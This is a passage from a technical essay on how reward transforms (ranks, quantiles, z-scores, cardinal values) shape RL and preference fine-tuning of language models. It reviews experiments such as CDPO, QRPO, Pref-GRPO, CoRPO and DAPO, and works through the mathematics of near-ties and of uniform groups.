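To measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to compare over 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, labellers said which response they preferred and the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Dollar amounts can be added up, because a \$5 improvement is worth five \$1 improvements, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a rating of 1. The five labellers reported that the extra question made each item take 6–10% longer. One pair with a high value, 6.34 after rescaling, compared a full answer about data structures with a response that consisted only of a spreadsheet error. The responses in a pair valued at 0.13 differed mainly in how formal and informative they were.

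The labellers stated these values without paying anything, and their answers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared set. The values still contain a usable signal, because a cardinal model trained on them predicted held-out values with 55.92% lower mean squared error than a DPO model trained on the choices alone. The comparison favours the cardinal model, which was trained on the quantity being predicted, but that training would not have helped if the values had been pure noise.

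Three experiments then compared DPO with a cardinal version, CDPO, which uses squared error to fit the policy to the stated value of each improvement. In the first, two models differed on only three prompts, and each method had to choose which model to favour. Labellers gave their values for each prompt and, separately, said which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, CDPO favoured the preferred model 90.27% of the time and DPO 83.29%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. Training adjusted only a single mixing weight, so the experiment is a clean test of whether the values help with trade-offs, and the results suggest that they do. The two methods agreed in 88% of trials, which suggests that the trade-off is often easy.

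The second experiment is the closest to a rank transform, because the labels came from a reward model. CDPO used the score difference for each pair, while DPO used only its sign. When each method trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, CDPO reached a mean reward 50% higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. On held-out pairs, the two methods performed similarly where the scores were close, and CDPO did better where the scores were far apart. The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about magnitudes: the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, so its magnitudes were correct by definition, and the methods also used different loss functions.

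For the third experiment, the same training recipe used the human data.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

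Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the importance weights and sorted the pairs into substance and style. As expected from the medical example, CDPO is no better when every win counts equally, does better where more is at stake, and is less accurate on style. However, both models are weak. They favour the worse response in most of the pairs that differ in substance, and each loses at least 94% of its Arena-Hard comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for these figures, and the results change greatly with the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, CDPO leads by 65% to 50% on the first measure, while at $\beta=0.25$ both methods score 34%, well below chance. The experiment supports the claim that cardinal labels redirect training towards important pairs, but gives little evidence of how much a well-tuned model would gain.

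### Equal movement on every prompt

The theorems above show that ranks don't determine how to trade prompts off against each other. Training makes some trade-off anyway. With the reference quantile as the reward and no ties, the optimal policy moves equally far from the reference model on every prompt, as noted earlier, and a short derivation shows why. Let $u$ be the quantile of a response. Because the reference model's quantiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the exact solution becomes the following, where the constant $Z$, called the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to one:

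$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

The prompt does not appear in the formula for $Z$. The KL divergence is the policy's average of the logarithm of this ratio, an identity that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses for policies of this form:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u]}{\beta} - \log Z, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u] = \frac{1}{1-e^{-1/\beta}} - \beta .$$

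At $\beta=0.1$ the mean quantile is 0.900 and $\log Z$ is 7.697, so the divergence is $0.900/0.1 - 7.697 = 1.303$ nats on every prompt. For small $\beta$ the divergence is approximately $\log(1/\beta) - 1$.

Raw scores divide the movement very differently. Suppose the reference model's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread $s$. Multiplying that distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of $\mu + s^2/\beta$. The KL divergence between the two is

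$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(s^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

The level $\mu$ cancels, but the spread appears squared. The table compares the two kinds of reward, using $\beta=1$ for raw scores and $\beta=0.1$ for quantiles.

| Spread of raw scores | KL, raw scores | Win rate, raw scores | KL, quantiles | Win rate, quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 53% | 1.303 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 64% | 1.303 | 90% |
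| 1 | 0.5 | 76% | 1.303 | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 92% | 1.303 | 90% |

With raw scores, the policy moves 400 times as far from the reference model on a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 as on one where it is 0.1. With quantiles, it moves equally far on both, and its mean raw score rises by about 1.5 standard deviations on each, which is 3 points on the first prompt and 0.15 on the second. These figures assume that the policy can reach its optimum on each prompt separately. Group rank advantages also give prompts roughly equal weight at each training step, because every group of eight without ties receives the same eight numbers. Z-scores do too, because their squares always add up to the group size. Mean-centred advantages, by contrast, grow with the standard deviation.

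The exact value of $Z$ comes from Matrenok and colleagues, and their method, QRPO, depends on it. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives a target for each individual response:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = u - \beta\log Z .$$

QRPO fits the policy to this target by squared error. For raw scores the same equation holds with $r$ in place of $u$, but $Z$ is then the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and a few very high scores dominate that average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed scores with a spread of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. DPO avoids the problem by subtracting one response's equation from another's, which cancels $Z$ but limits it to learning from pairs. QRPO can learn from single responses collected in advance, and a given $\beta$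 has the same effect whatever the scale of the original rewards. Both advantages, like the equal division between prompts, come from the transformed rewards having the same distribution on every prompt.

Weighting prompts equally did not visibly lower mean scores in the QRPO experiments. The most useful comparison is with REBEL, which fits the raw score difference between two responses and so keeps the magnitudes. Across two models and two chat datasets, QRPO policies had equal or slightly higher mean raw scores than REBEL policies on held-out prompts. With a Llama model trained on Magpie-Air, for example, QRPO scored 0.197 and REBEL 0.194. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, QRPO scored 32.7% and REBEL 26.1%. Mean raw score, unlike win rate, reflects the size of gains, so these results are evidence that discarding magnitudes can lower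 scores only slightly. But QRPO learns from single responses and REBEL from pairs, and this difference could have masked a loss.

### The case for equal division

Equal division protects the policy when differences in spread come from the reward model and not from the stakes. Suppose a reward model gives some prompts twice the spread they should have, perhaps because it is too sensitive to formatting. That error quadruples the KL divergence on those prompts if training uses raw scores, but has no effect if it uses quantiles. Such errors are plausible, since Balashankar and colleagues found that their reward model's calibration varied from prompt to prompt. They also report that switching to calibrated rewards reduced reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better responses.

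Suppose two prompts have spreads of 0.1 and 2, and the total budget is 2.005 nats, which is what raw scores use at $\beta=1$. On a prompt with spread $s$ and normally distributed scores, $k$ nats can produce a gain of at most $s\sqrt{2k}$. If the spreads are real, raw scores give a total gain of 4.01, while an equal split of the budget gives at most 2.97, or 26% less. If the spreads are an artefact and the true spread is 1 on both prompts, the equal split gives up to 2.83, while the split based on raw scores gives 2.10, again 26% less. In this simple case, wrongly trusting the spreads loses the same fraction of the achievable gain as wrongly ignoring them, so the choice between raw scores and an equal split depends on which mistake is more likely.

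Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, defend equal weighting on principle. They require any evaluation of a model to satisfy two conditions. In a single comparison, it must give a higher value to a response that people are more likely to prefer, and it must weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that the only evaluations that qualify are averages of $h(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model's response beats a competitor's and $h$ is any increasing function. Setting $h(p)=p$ gives the ordinary win rate. Giving medical prompts more weight than their frequency warrants would break the second condition.

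The theorem is a good guide to what comparison data can support, but it doesn't establish that common prompts matter more than dangerous ones, because its condition about frequency already assumes they do. Zhang and Ranganath do allow for magnitude through the choice of $h$. If $h$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average of $h(p)$ equals the difference in mean reward, and P would beat Q. However, comparisons can't measure such large differences in reward. A response that trails by 101 points should win about once in $10^{44}$ comparisons, and one that trails by 20 about once in 500 million. A labeller who sees either pair a few times will choose the same response every time.

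Developers can keep ranks and still choose how much gains on each prompt count. At $\beta=0.1$, multiplying a prompt's quantiles by a weight of 10 after the transform raises its KL divergence from 1.3 to 3.6 nats. Developers need a source for the weights, such as stated payments or their own list of high-stakes topics. Training for success in at least one of $k$ attempts no longer supplies such weights once rewards are quantiles. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok and colleagues derive the optimal policy for maximising the best quantile in $k$ attempts. Their formula reshapes the rewards within each prompt but uses the same function for all prompts, so every prompt still gets the same KL divergence. The reference model's quantiles average one half on every prompt, so no prompt counts as harder than another.

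Prompt weights would not help with the medical question at the start, because the disastrous failures and the small gains belong to the same prompt. A weight of 10 would multiply both the reward for answering directly and the penalty for the failures, and the direct answer would still win 95% of its comparisons.

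## What do near-ties do to the gradient?

Ranking shrinks large gaps between scores and stretches small ones. Suppose a group contains only two responses, scored 1.00 and 1.01. Reward models are rarely accurate to a hundredth of a point, so the order of these scores is nearly random. The rank formula still gives one response 2 and the other −2, as it would if the scores were 1 and 4.

### How often is the order wrong?

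Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, model a score as a response's true quality plus a random error, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the error, and suppose that the errors are independent and normally distributed. If one response is truly better by $\delta$, the difference between the two scores has a mean of $\delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\tau$, because the variances of independent errors add. The reward model gets the order wrong when that difference comes out negative, which happens with probability

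$$P_{\text{wrong}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2\,\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table uses $\tau=0.5$ and groups of two.

| True gap | Chance of wrong order | Size of rank gap in one step | Average rank gap over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.4% | 4 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 44.4% | 4 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 24.0% | 4 | 2.08 |
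| 1 | 7.9% | 4 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 4 | 4.00 |

A wrong order reverses the sign of the gap, so the average is $4(1-2P_{\text{wrong}})$. Averaging therefore restores some of the magnitude that each step discards. When the true gap is well below the reward model's error, the average is almost proportional to the gap. The average levels off for larger gaps, and tripling the gap from 1 to 3 raises it by only 19%, because the reward model already orders nearly every pair correctly.

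The recovery is also slow. For a true gap of 0.01, ranks need about 7,900 pairs before the average is even as large as its standard error. Mean-centred advantages need about 5,000, so they are not much better at resolving a single near-tie. They do reduce the near-ties' share of the batch's total squared advantage. If half the pairs have a true gap of 0.01 and half have a true gap of 3, that share is about 5% with mean-centring and 50% with ranks.

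### Which errors average out?

Most reward models give the same response the same score every time, so scoring it again does not average out the error. Errors have to average out across different responses, which push the shared parameters in different directions. They do so if they are unrelated to anything the policy can learn to repeat.

Suppose instead that a reward model adds 0.02 points to every response that ends with a summary and makes no other error. If two responses are equally good but only one has a summary, that one always ranks higher, so the rank gap averages the full 4, while the mean-centred gap is 0.02. If we add random error with $\tau=0.5$, the average rank gap falls to 0.09, because the error often reverses the order. Making a reward model more precise without removing its bias can therefore make training on ranks exploit the bias about 44 times as strongly. Without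 a KL penalty, training keeps favouring summaries until every response in the group ends with one.

A language model acting as judge can make both kinds of error. Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with checkable constraints, fixed 16 responses to each, and scored every group ten times with their model-based reward. The sign of a response's advantage flipped 18.6% of the time. Since the responses never changed, this error came entirely from the judge, and more scoring would average it out. The reward also placed a response that met fewer constraints above one that met more in 14.8% of comparisons. Repeated scoring can't remove the part of that error that recurs every time. Adding a program that checked the constraints cut the rate of sign flips to 11.8% and the rate of misordered pairs to 3.1%. The sign-flip rates are for advantages measured from the group mean. They could differ for ranks,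 where the sign depends on whether a response is in the top half.

### Tight groups and wide groups

Z-scores share one part of this problem with ranks, since both weight groups roughly equally. In Li and colleagues' model, the variance of the scores in a group is approximately $\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2$, so error accounts for a fraction

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}$$

of the variance. If the true qualities of four responses are 6, 7, 8 and 9, and $\tau=0.5$, that fraction is 17%. If they are 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, it is 99.95%. Z-scores and ranks nevertheless give the two groups equal weight. With mean-centring, the second group counts for less because its scores usually lie closer together, although the error still reaches the policy at its original size.

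Ranking can also reinforce a poor response when a group contains both near-ties and a large gap. For example, scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 10 have z-scores of −0.58, −0.58, −0.57 and 1.73, which push the three poor responses down almost equally. Their rank advantages are −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, so ranking reinforces the third response even though it scores nearly nine points below the best and only 0.02 above the worst.

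If new random errors reordered the bottom three responses each time, each response would average −0.67, which is sensible for three equally poor responses beside a good one. But if the third response ranks highest of the three because of a repeatable quirk, such as an extra heading, it gets 0.67 every time. A z-score would give that quirk little weight while the group included the outlier. If the policy learned to write responses like the outlier every time, the spread would shrink and z-scores would start to amplify the quirk too.

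### What happens without the division?

Most of the experiments compare z-scores with mean-centred advantages. Applying their results to ranks is an inference from the fact that z-scores and ranks both give groups with closely spaced rewards as much weight as groups with widely spread ones.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight responses to each, scored by the reward model Athene-RM-8B. They ran GRPO with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions judged by GPT-4o, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It also raised the win rate on the creative-writing part of another benchmark, ArenaHard, from 61.1% to 68.1%, and made the responses slightly more varied. Two versions of their method that reward diversity as well as quality showed similar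 gains, except that one fell from 69.7% to 68.8% on ArenaHard. On mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference, as their theoretical model predicts when the reward contains no noise.

Removing the division also changes the average size of the updates, which could explain part of the gain. Weng and colleagues addressed this by multiplying their mean-centred advantages by 6. A group whose rewards have a standard deviation of one sixth then gets the same advantages as it would with the division, while groups with less spread get smaller advantages and groups with more spread get larger ones.

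In Weng and colleagues' diagnostic run, a 7-billion-parameter policy at first learned at about the same rate with both methods. The mean-centred version then improved faster and reached a higher peak on both the training reward and a separate test of instruction following. They report only smoothed curves and used a different judge from the one in their main experiments, so the run is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

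Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied a different consequence of low reward spread in training agents. In *RAGEN-2*, they sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured two parts of the gradient. The part from the reward grew steadily with the variance, while the part from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output stayed the same and so made up a larger share of the update on low-variance prompts. They argue that this pushes the policy towards generic reasoning that ignores the prompt. They write in the text that the reward gradient nearly vanishes at the lowest variances, but in the figure caption they describe substantial gradients with almost no useful signal.

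Their mathematical argument fits the first description. They prove that, with mean-centred advantages, the reward gradient is at most a constant times the group's standard deviation. Ranks have no such limit, because a group of near-ties gets the same advantages as any other group. This suggests that training on ranks would make the penalties less likely to dominate on these prompts, but the policy would be more likely to follow scoring errors.

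Some evidence favours dividing by the standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to recommend films, books and music. In one version, the reward is the share of people answering a request who named the recommended title. Suppose only one list in a group of eight has a title that anyone named at a given position, and one person out of 40 named it. The rewards are 0.025 for that list and 0 for the others. With the sample standard deviation, the z-scores are 2.47 and −0.35, the same as if all 40 people had named the title. The example also holds for ranks, since averaged ranks give 2 and −0.29 in both cases.

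Training on this reward with z-scores diverged in one run that had no control on list length. With the control, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with z-scores retrieved 22.5% of the titles that people had named, against 22.0% when the reward was divided by the whole batch's standard deviation. This is possibly because the size of the reward depends partly on how many people happened to reply. A title that one person named earns 1 if nobody else replied and 0.025 if 39 others did. Dividing by the group's spread removes this dependence, so a small spread is not always a sign of noise.

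### Did ranking help Pref-GRPO?

The most direct test of ranks comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on eight images per prompt. When they used z-scores of rewards from the reward model HPSv2, the rewards kept rising while the images became over-saturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images grew unnaturally dark.

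Wang and colleagues blame what they call an illusory advantage. The images in a group get nearly equal scores, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered and its images failed sooner, which fits this explanation, although the two reward models also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues derive a gradient that grows in proportion to one over the standard deviation, but this holds only if the differences between scores stay fixed while the standard deviation falls. In practice the two shrink together, so a z-scored update stays the same size on tight groups when it ought to shrink.

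The Pref-GRPO method replaces the scores with win rates. A separate model compares every pair of images in the group and picks the better one, and each image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. GRPO then turns the win rates into z-scores. If the model's choices are consistent, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and the z-scores are ±0.22, ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53, which are the group rank advantages divided by 1.31. Every such group gets the same eight z-scores, even if its images are almost identical.

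Pref-GRPO therefore still amplifies near-ties. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores, but the z-scoring that follows cancels any difference in spread. The gain must have another source, and one of their experiments helps to identify it. They converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, keeping the reward model and changing only the transform. The table compares the results on two tests of whether images match their prompts.

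| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |
| The same, with 10% of verdicts flipped | 67.92 | 70.12 |

Ranking the scores gained 0.70 points on UniGenBench, and switching to the pairwise model gained another 5.14. The switch accounts for 88% of the total improvement on that test and 74% on GenEval. Wang and colleagues still credit ranking with making training stable, because the drift towards dark images was much weaker once they ranked the same scores. They show this with example images, not a measurement of darkness. The weaker drift counts against the simplest version of their explanation, since ranks amplify near-ties too. The drift may have come from occasional images with unusually high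 scores. In a group of eight, the z-score of a raw score can reach 2.65, while the z-score of a win rate can't exceed 1.53 when the verdicts are consistent.

The comparator's larger contribution is consistent with the error model. When a reward model scores two images separately, the errors in both scores affect the comparison. A model that sees both images at once may estimate the difference with less error. With $\tau=0.5$ and a true gap of 0.5, halving the error in the difference reduces the chance of ranking the images in the wrong order from 24% to 7.9%.

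Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random lowered the UniGenBench score by only 1.54 points. This turns a win probability $w$ into $0.1+0.8w$, which shrinks every average gap by a fifth but keeps the order. The small loss shows that training on win rates is robust to errors that average out, but the experiment does not test a comparator that makes the same mistake each time.

### Exact ties

Exact ties are common when a checker marks responses right or wrong, or when a judge uses a short scale. A program that sorts the scores has to put tied responses in some order. If four responses all score 1, sorting gives them advantages of −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, and the policy receives a full-sized update even though their scores are identical. Giving tied responses the average of their ranks makes all four advantages 0.

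Random tie-breaking also averages to zero, but it adds noise at every step. A fixed rule can be worse because it can introduce a consistent bias. Suppose a server stores responses in the order they finish, and sorting keeps ties in that order. Shorter responses tend to finish first, so they would systematically rank higher in ties. With six right answers and two wrong ones, the shortest right answer might get 2 and the longest −0.86, so training would make a correct answer less likely because it is long. Giving tied responses their average rank assigns 0.57 to all six right answers and −1.71 to both wrong ones.

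For rewards of 0 and 1, average ranks keep all the information that mean-centring keeps, as the earlier formulas for right and wrong answers showed. This is because the average ranks of right and wrong answers are always $G/2$ apart, however many answers are right, just as their mean-centred rewards are always 1 apart.

Average ranks apply only to exact ties, so rewards that differ only in the tenth decimal place still get the full rank spacing. The rank formula has no equivalent of the small constant that programs usually add to the standard deviation when computing z-scores. That constant prevents division by zero, and it also shrinks the z-scores of nearly tied groups. The recommender experiments used 0.0001, so a group with a standard deviation of 0.0001 got z-scores half the usual size, and groups with less spread got even smaller ones.

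### Remedies

A tie margin treats two responses as tied unless their scores differ by more than some amount $m$. The margin can't simply sort responses into tied sets. With $m=0.5$ and scores of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, the middle response ties with both of the others, but the top one beats the bottom one. Counting wins and losses avoids the problem:

$$A_i=\frac{2\,(\text{wins}_i-\text{losses}_i)}{G-1}.$$

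Without a margin, this is the ordinary rank formula, with tied scores given their average rank. With a margin of 0.5, scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 10 give −0.67, −0.67, −0.67 and 2, so the gradient no longer pushes the third response up. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 all give 0.

The margin has to reflect the size of the error. If $\tau=0.5$, two equally good responses will still differ by more than 0.9 in about 20% of pairs. A margin also creates a sudden jump, because a gap just below it counts as a tie and a gap just above it counts as a full win. We can smooth the jump by replacing each win or loss with a probability that depends on the score difference, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Both the margin and the probabilities give up part of the reason for ranking, because they work only if a point means roughly the same thing on every prompt. Dividing all the scores by a thousand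 would turn every pair into a tie.

Batch-level scaling subtracts each group's mean from its scores, then divides the results by their standard deviation across the whole batch. If one group scores 6, 7, 8 and 9 and another scores 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, the advantages are about ±1.90 and ±0.63 in the first group and ±0.019 and ±0.006 in the second. The first group's spread remains a hundred times larger, and multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the advantages unchanged.

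*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) applies batch-level scaling to image models. It also raises the size of each mean-centred reward to a power greater than one while keeping its sign, so small gaps count for even less. This is nearly the opposite of ranking. On FLUX.1-dev, the method scored 0.67 on GenEval, against 0.54 for ordinary GRPO and 0.66 before training. Because the method changes both the scaling and the power, the result does not show how much batch-level scaling contributed. A power above one would also magnify outliers caused by scoring errors.

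Batch-level scaling does nothing after ranking, because every ranked group without ties already has the same standard deviation. A developer who wants ranks could instead weight each group by the spread of its raw scores, but this also brings back the problem of prompts whose scores are spread out for no good reason.

Dropping low-spread prompts is a cruder form of weighting. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues sort the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the highest until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model with four tasks, including Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses slippery ice. The average peak success rate rose by 3.7 points with GRPO and by 0.8 points with Dr. GRPO. The larger gain with GRPO fits the idea that filtering helps most where the algorithm would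 otherwise amplify tight groups. But PPO gained 6.9 points, and it does not standardise rewards within groups, so amplification can't be the whole explanation. The gains also varied by task, and GRPO's success rate on FrozenLake fell by 3.0 points.

The variance of rewards is only a proxy for how much the policy can learn from them. When Wang and colleagues made movement in FrozenLake more random, filtering kept its advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it between 80% and 100%. At that point, equally good strategies could earn very different rewards by luck, so high variance no longer meant that the policy had something to learn.

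Filtering can work with ranks if the developer measures the spread of scores before ranking. A pairwise judge gives no scores, and its win rates have the same spread in every group where its verdicts are consistent. Neither filtering nor batch-level scaling helps with near-ties inside a group with a wide spread of scores. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 10 have a standard deviation of 3.9, so a filter would probably keep the group, and ranking would still reinforce the response that scored 1.02.

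## What happens when every sample is bad, or every sample is good?

Group rank advantages make the top half of every group more likely and the bottom half less likely, regardless of how good the responses are. Ranking therefore reinforces half of the failures in an all-failure group like group C and discourages half of the successes in an all-success group like group D.

Mean-centred advantages have a similar fault, because some response must score above the average unless all the scores are equal. But when a few responses succeed, mean-centring can avoid reinforcing the failures. Suppose two responses succeed with scores of 6 and 5, while six fail with scores from −1 down to −1.5. The mean is about 0.44, so mean-centring gives all six failures negative advantages. Ranking gives two of them positive advantages, because they come third and fourth. In groups of two, z-scores are no better than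 ranks, because they are always 1 and −1 when the scores differ. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO then depends only on which response has the higher reward.

### A wrong answer with a positive advantage

The most direct study of reinforced failures uses mean-centred rewards. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to check other models' work. The model reads a question and two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and rates each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward depends on the right answer's rating minus the wrong one's: 1 for a difference of 3 or 4, 0.5 for 1 or 2, −1 for 0 to −2, and −2 for anything lower. A negative reward therefore means that the model failed to rate the right answer higher.

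In one example from Garg and colleagues, the first of two Python programs was correct. The model decided that the first program's binary search was flawed and rated the programs −1 and 1, for which it received a reward of −1. The group's average reward was −1.125, so this wrong verdict got an advantage of +0.125. Seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would give that average. In such a group, dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would raise the advantage of each of the seven milder failures to 0.38, and ranks with averaged ties would give each of them 0.29. In one batch from early in GRPO training, they found that 18% of the responses were failures with positive advantages.

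Their remedy puts a floor under the baseline:

$$b = \max(\text{threshold},\, \bar r), \qquad A_i = r_i - b .$$

With a threshold of 0, the wrong verdict above gets an advantage of −1. If the group's mean is above the threshold, the advantages are the usual mean-centred ones, so good responses are still compared with one another. Early in training, only about 30% of responses came from groups whose mean was above the threshold, and this share later rose to 80%.

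Garg and colleagues trained separate models on coding and mathematics questions and tested each on both subjects. In the table, mean@16 is the average accuracy over 16 attempts per question, and pass@16 is the share of questions the model got right at least once in those attempts.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO mean@16 | CoRPO mean@16 | GRPO pass@16 | CoRPO pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
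| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

CoRPO is slightly worse on the subject it was trained on and slightly better on the other. Garg and colleagues interpret this as evidence that GRPO overfits to its training subject, but the differences are small for test sets of 157 mathematics and 196 coding questions. The 1.3-point lead in pass@16 on mathematics is about two questions. CoRPO also learned hard problems more slowly. Halfway through training on coding, its pass@16 on hard coding questions was 75.6%, compared with 87.0% for GRPO, though the two finished within a point of each other.

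The experiment can't isolate the harm from reinforcing failures, because the floor also shrinks the advantages of successes. In a group with a mean of −1, a reward of 1 gets an advantage of 2 under mean-centring and 1 under CoRPO. Garg and colleagues also discarded every group whose rewards were all equal, so the model never trained on a group whose responses all failed equally badly.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

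When a checker gives only 0 or 1, equal rewards are common. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ responses get the same reward with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G .$$

Every mean-centred advantage in such a uniform group is zero, and so is every rank advantage if ties share their average rank. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems for which its creators had recorded how often the model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts. They calculated that 59% of groups of four would be uniform, compared with 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved another 7.2%, so larger groups would not help with those.

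The mix of all-bad and all-good groups depends on the task. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a reasoning run with 16 responses per prompt in which nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early on and about 35% at the end. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone apps, most groups that had little variation after training had a mean reward near 1.

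DAPO, a training method from 2025, keeps sampling prompts until it has enough mixed groups and discards the uniform ones. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, this raised success on the hardest quarter of prompts faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. Each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so the simulation leaves out any learning that transfers between prompts. *NGRPO* (2025) objects that DAPO wastes the all-wrong groups. *Beyond Variance* (2026) argues instead that uniform groups are frequent but harmless, because a zero gradient avoids spurious updates.

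Another remedy is to measure each reward against a fixed value. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give every right answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer −1, whatever the rest of the group did. To see what this does to an all-wrong group, start with the average gradient of the log-probability of a wrong answer, which is $\nabla\log(1-p) = -\nabla p/(1-p)$. The advantage of −1 reverses its sign, and all-wrong groups occur with probability $(1-p)^G$, so their expected contribution to the update is

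$$(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p .$$

Making every failed sample less likely moves the model towards a higher success rate on average, even when the group contains no correct answer to imitate.

Nie and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for 200 steps with groups of four. In one run of their group-mean baseline, which used z-score advantages, 69% of 800 logged groups were uniform (55% all wrong and 14.5% all right). Over seven runs of each method, accuracy averaged 73.8% with the fixed reference and 28.4% with the group-mean baseline, barely above the untrained model's 25.5%.

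Much of this 45-point gap may not come from better mathematics. On a second test, with 200 problems of the same kind and sampled answers of up to 512 tokens, the untrained model already scored 81.4%. The group-mean baseline scored 85.3% and the fixed reference 93.2%, a lead of only about 8 points. The main test may have rejected many sound answers because they ran too long or lacked the required marker before the final number. If so, training mostly taught the model to finish in the right format.

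Larger groups also narrow the gap between the fixed reference and the group-mean baseline. With eight responses per prompt, the fixed reference scored 85.8% on the main test and the baseline scored 81.7%. On MATH-500, a harder set, the baseline scored higher, at 32.3% compared with 29.3% over three runs each. A 2-billion-parameter model that started at 17.4% did not improve with the fixed reference. Nie and colleagues did not compare their method with DAPO, so it is unclear whether using uniform groups works better than replacing them.

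### The case for reinforcing the least bad response

Reinforcing a failure can be right. A weak policy has no good responses to learn from, but it improves if it learns to produce its −6 responses more often than its −9 responses. Advantages are also inherently relative. Because probabilities must sum to one, making one response less likely always makes others more likely.

The formal version of this defence rests on the property of baselines mentioned earlier. If $b$ does not depend on the sampled response, it drops out of the expected update:

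$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla\pi(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0 .$$

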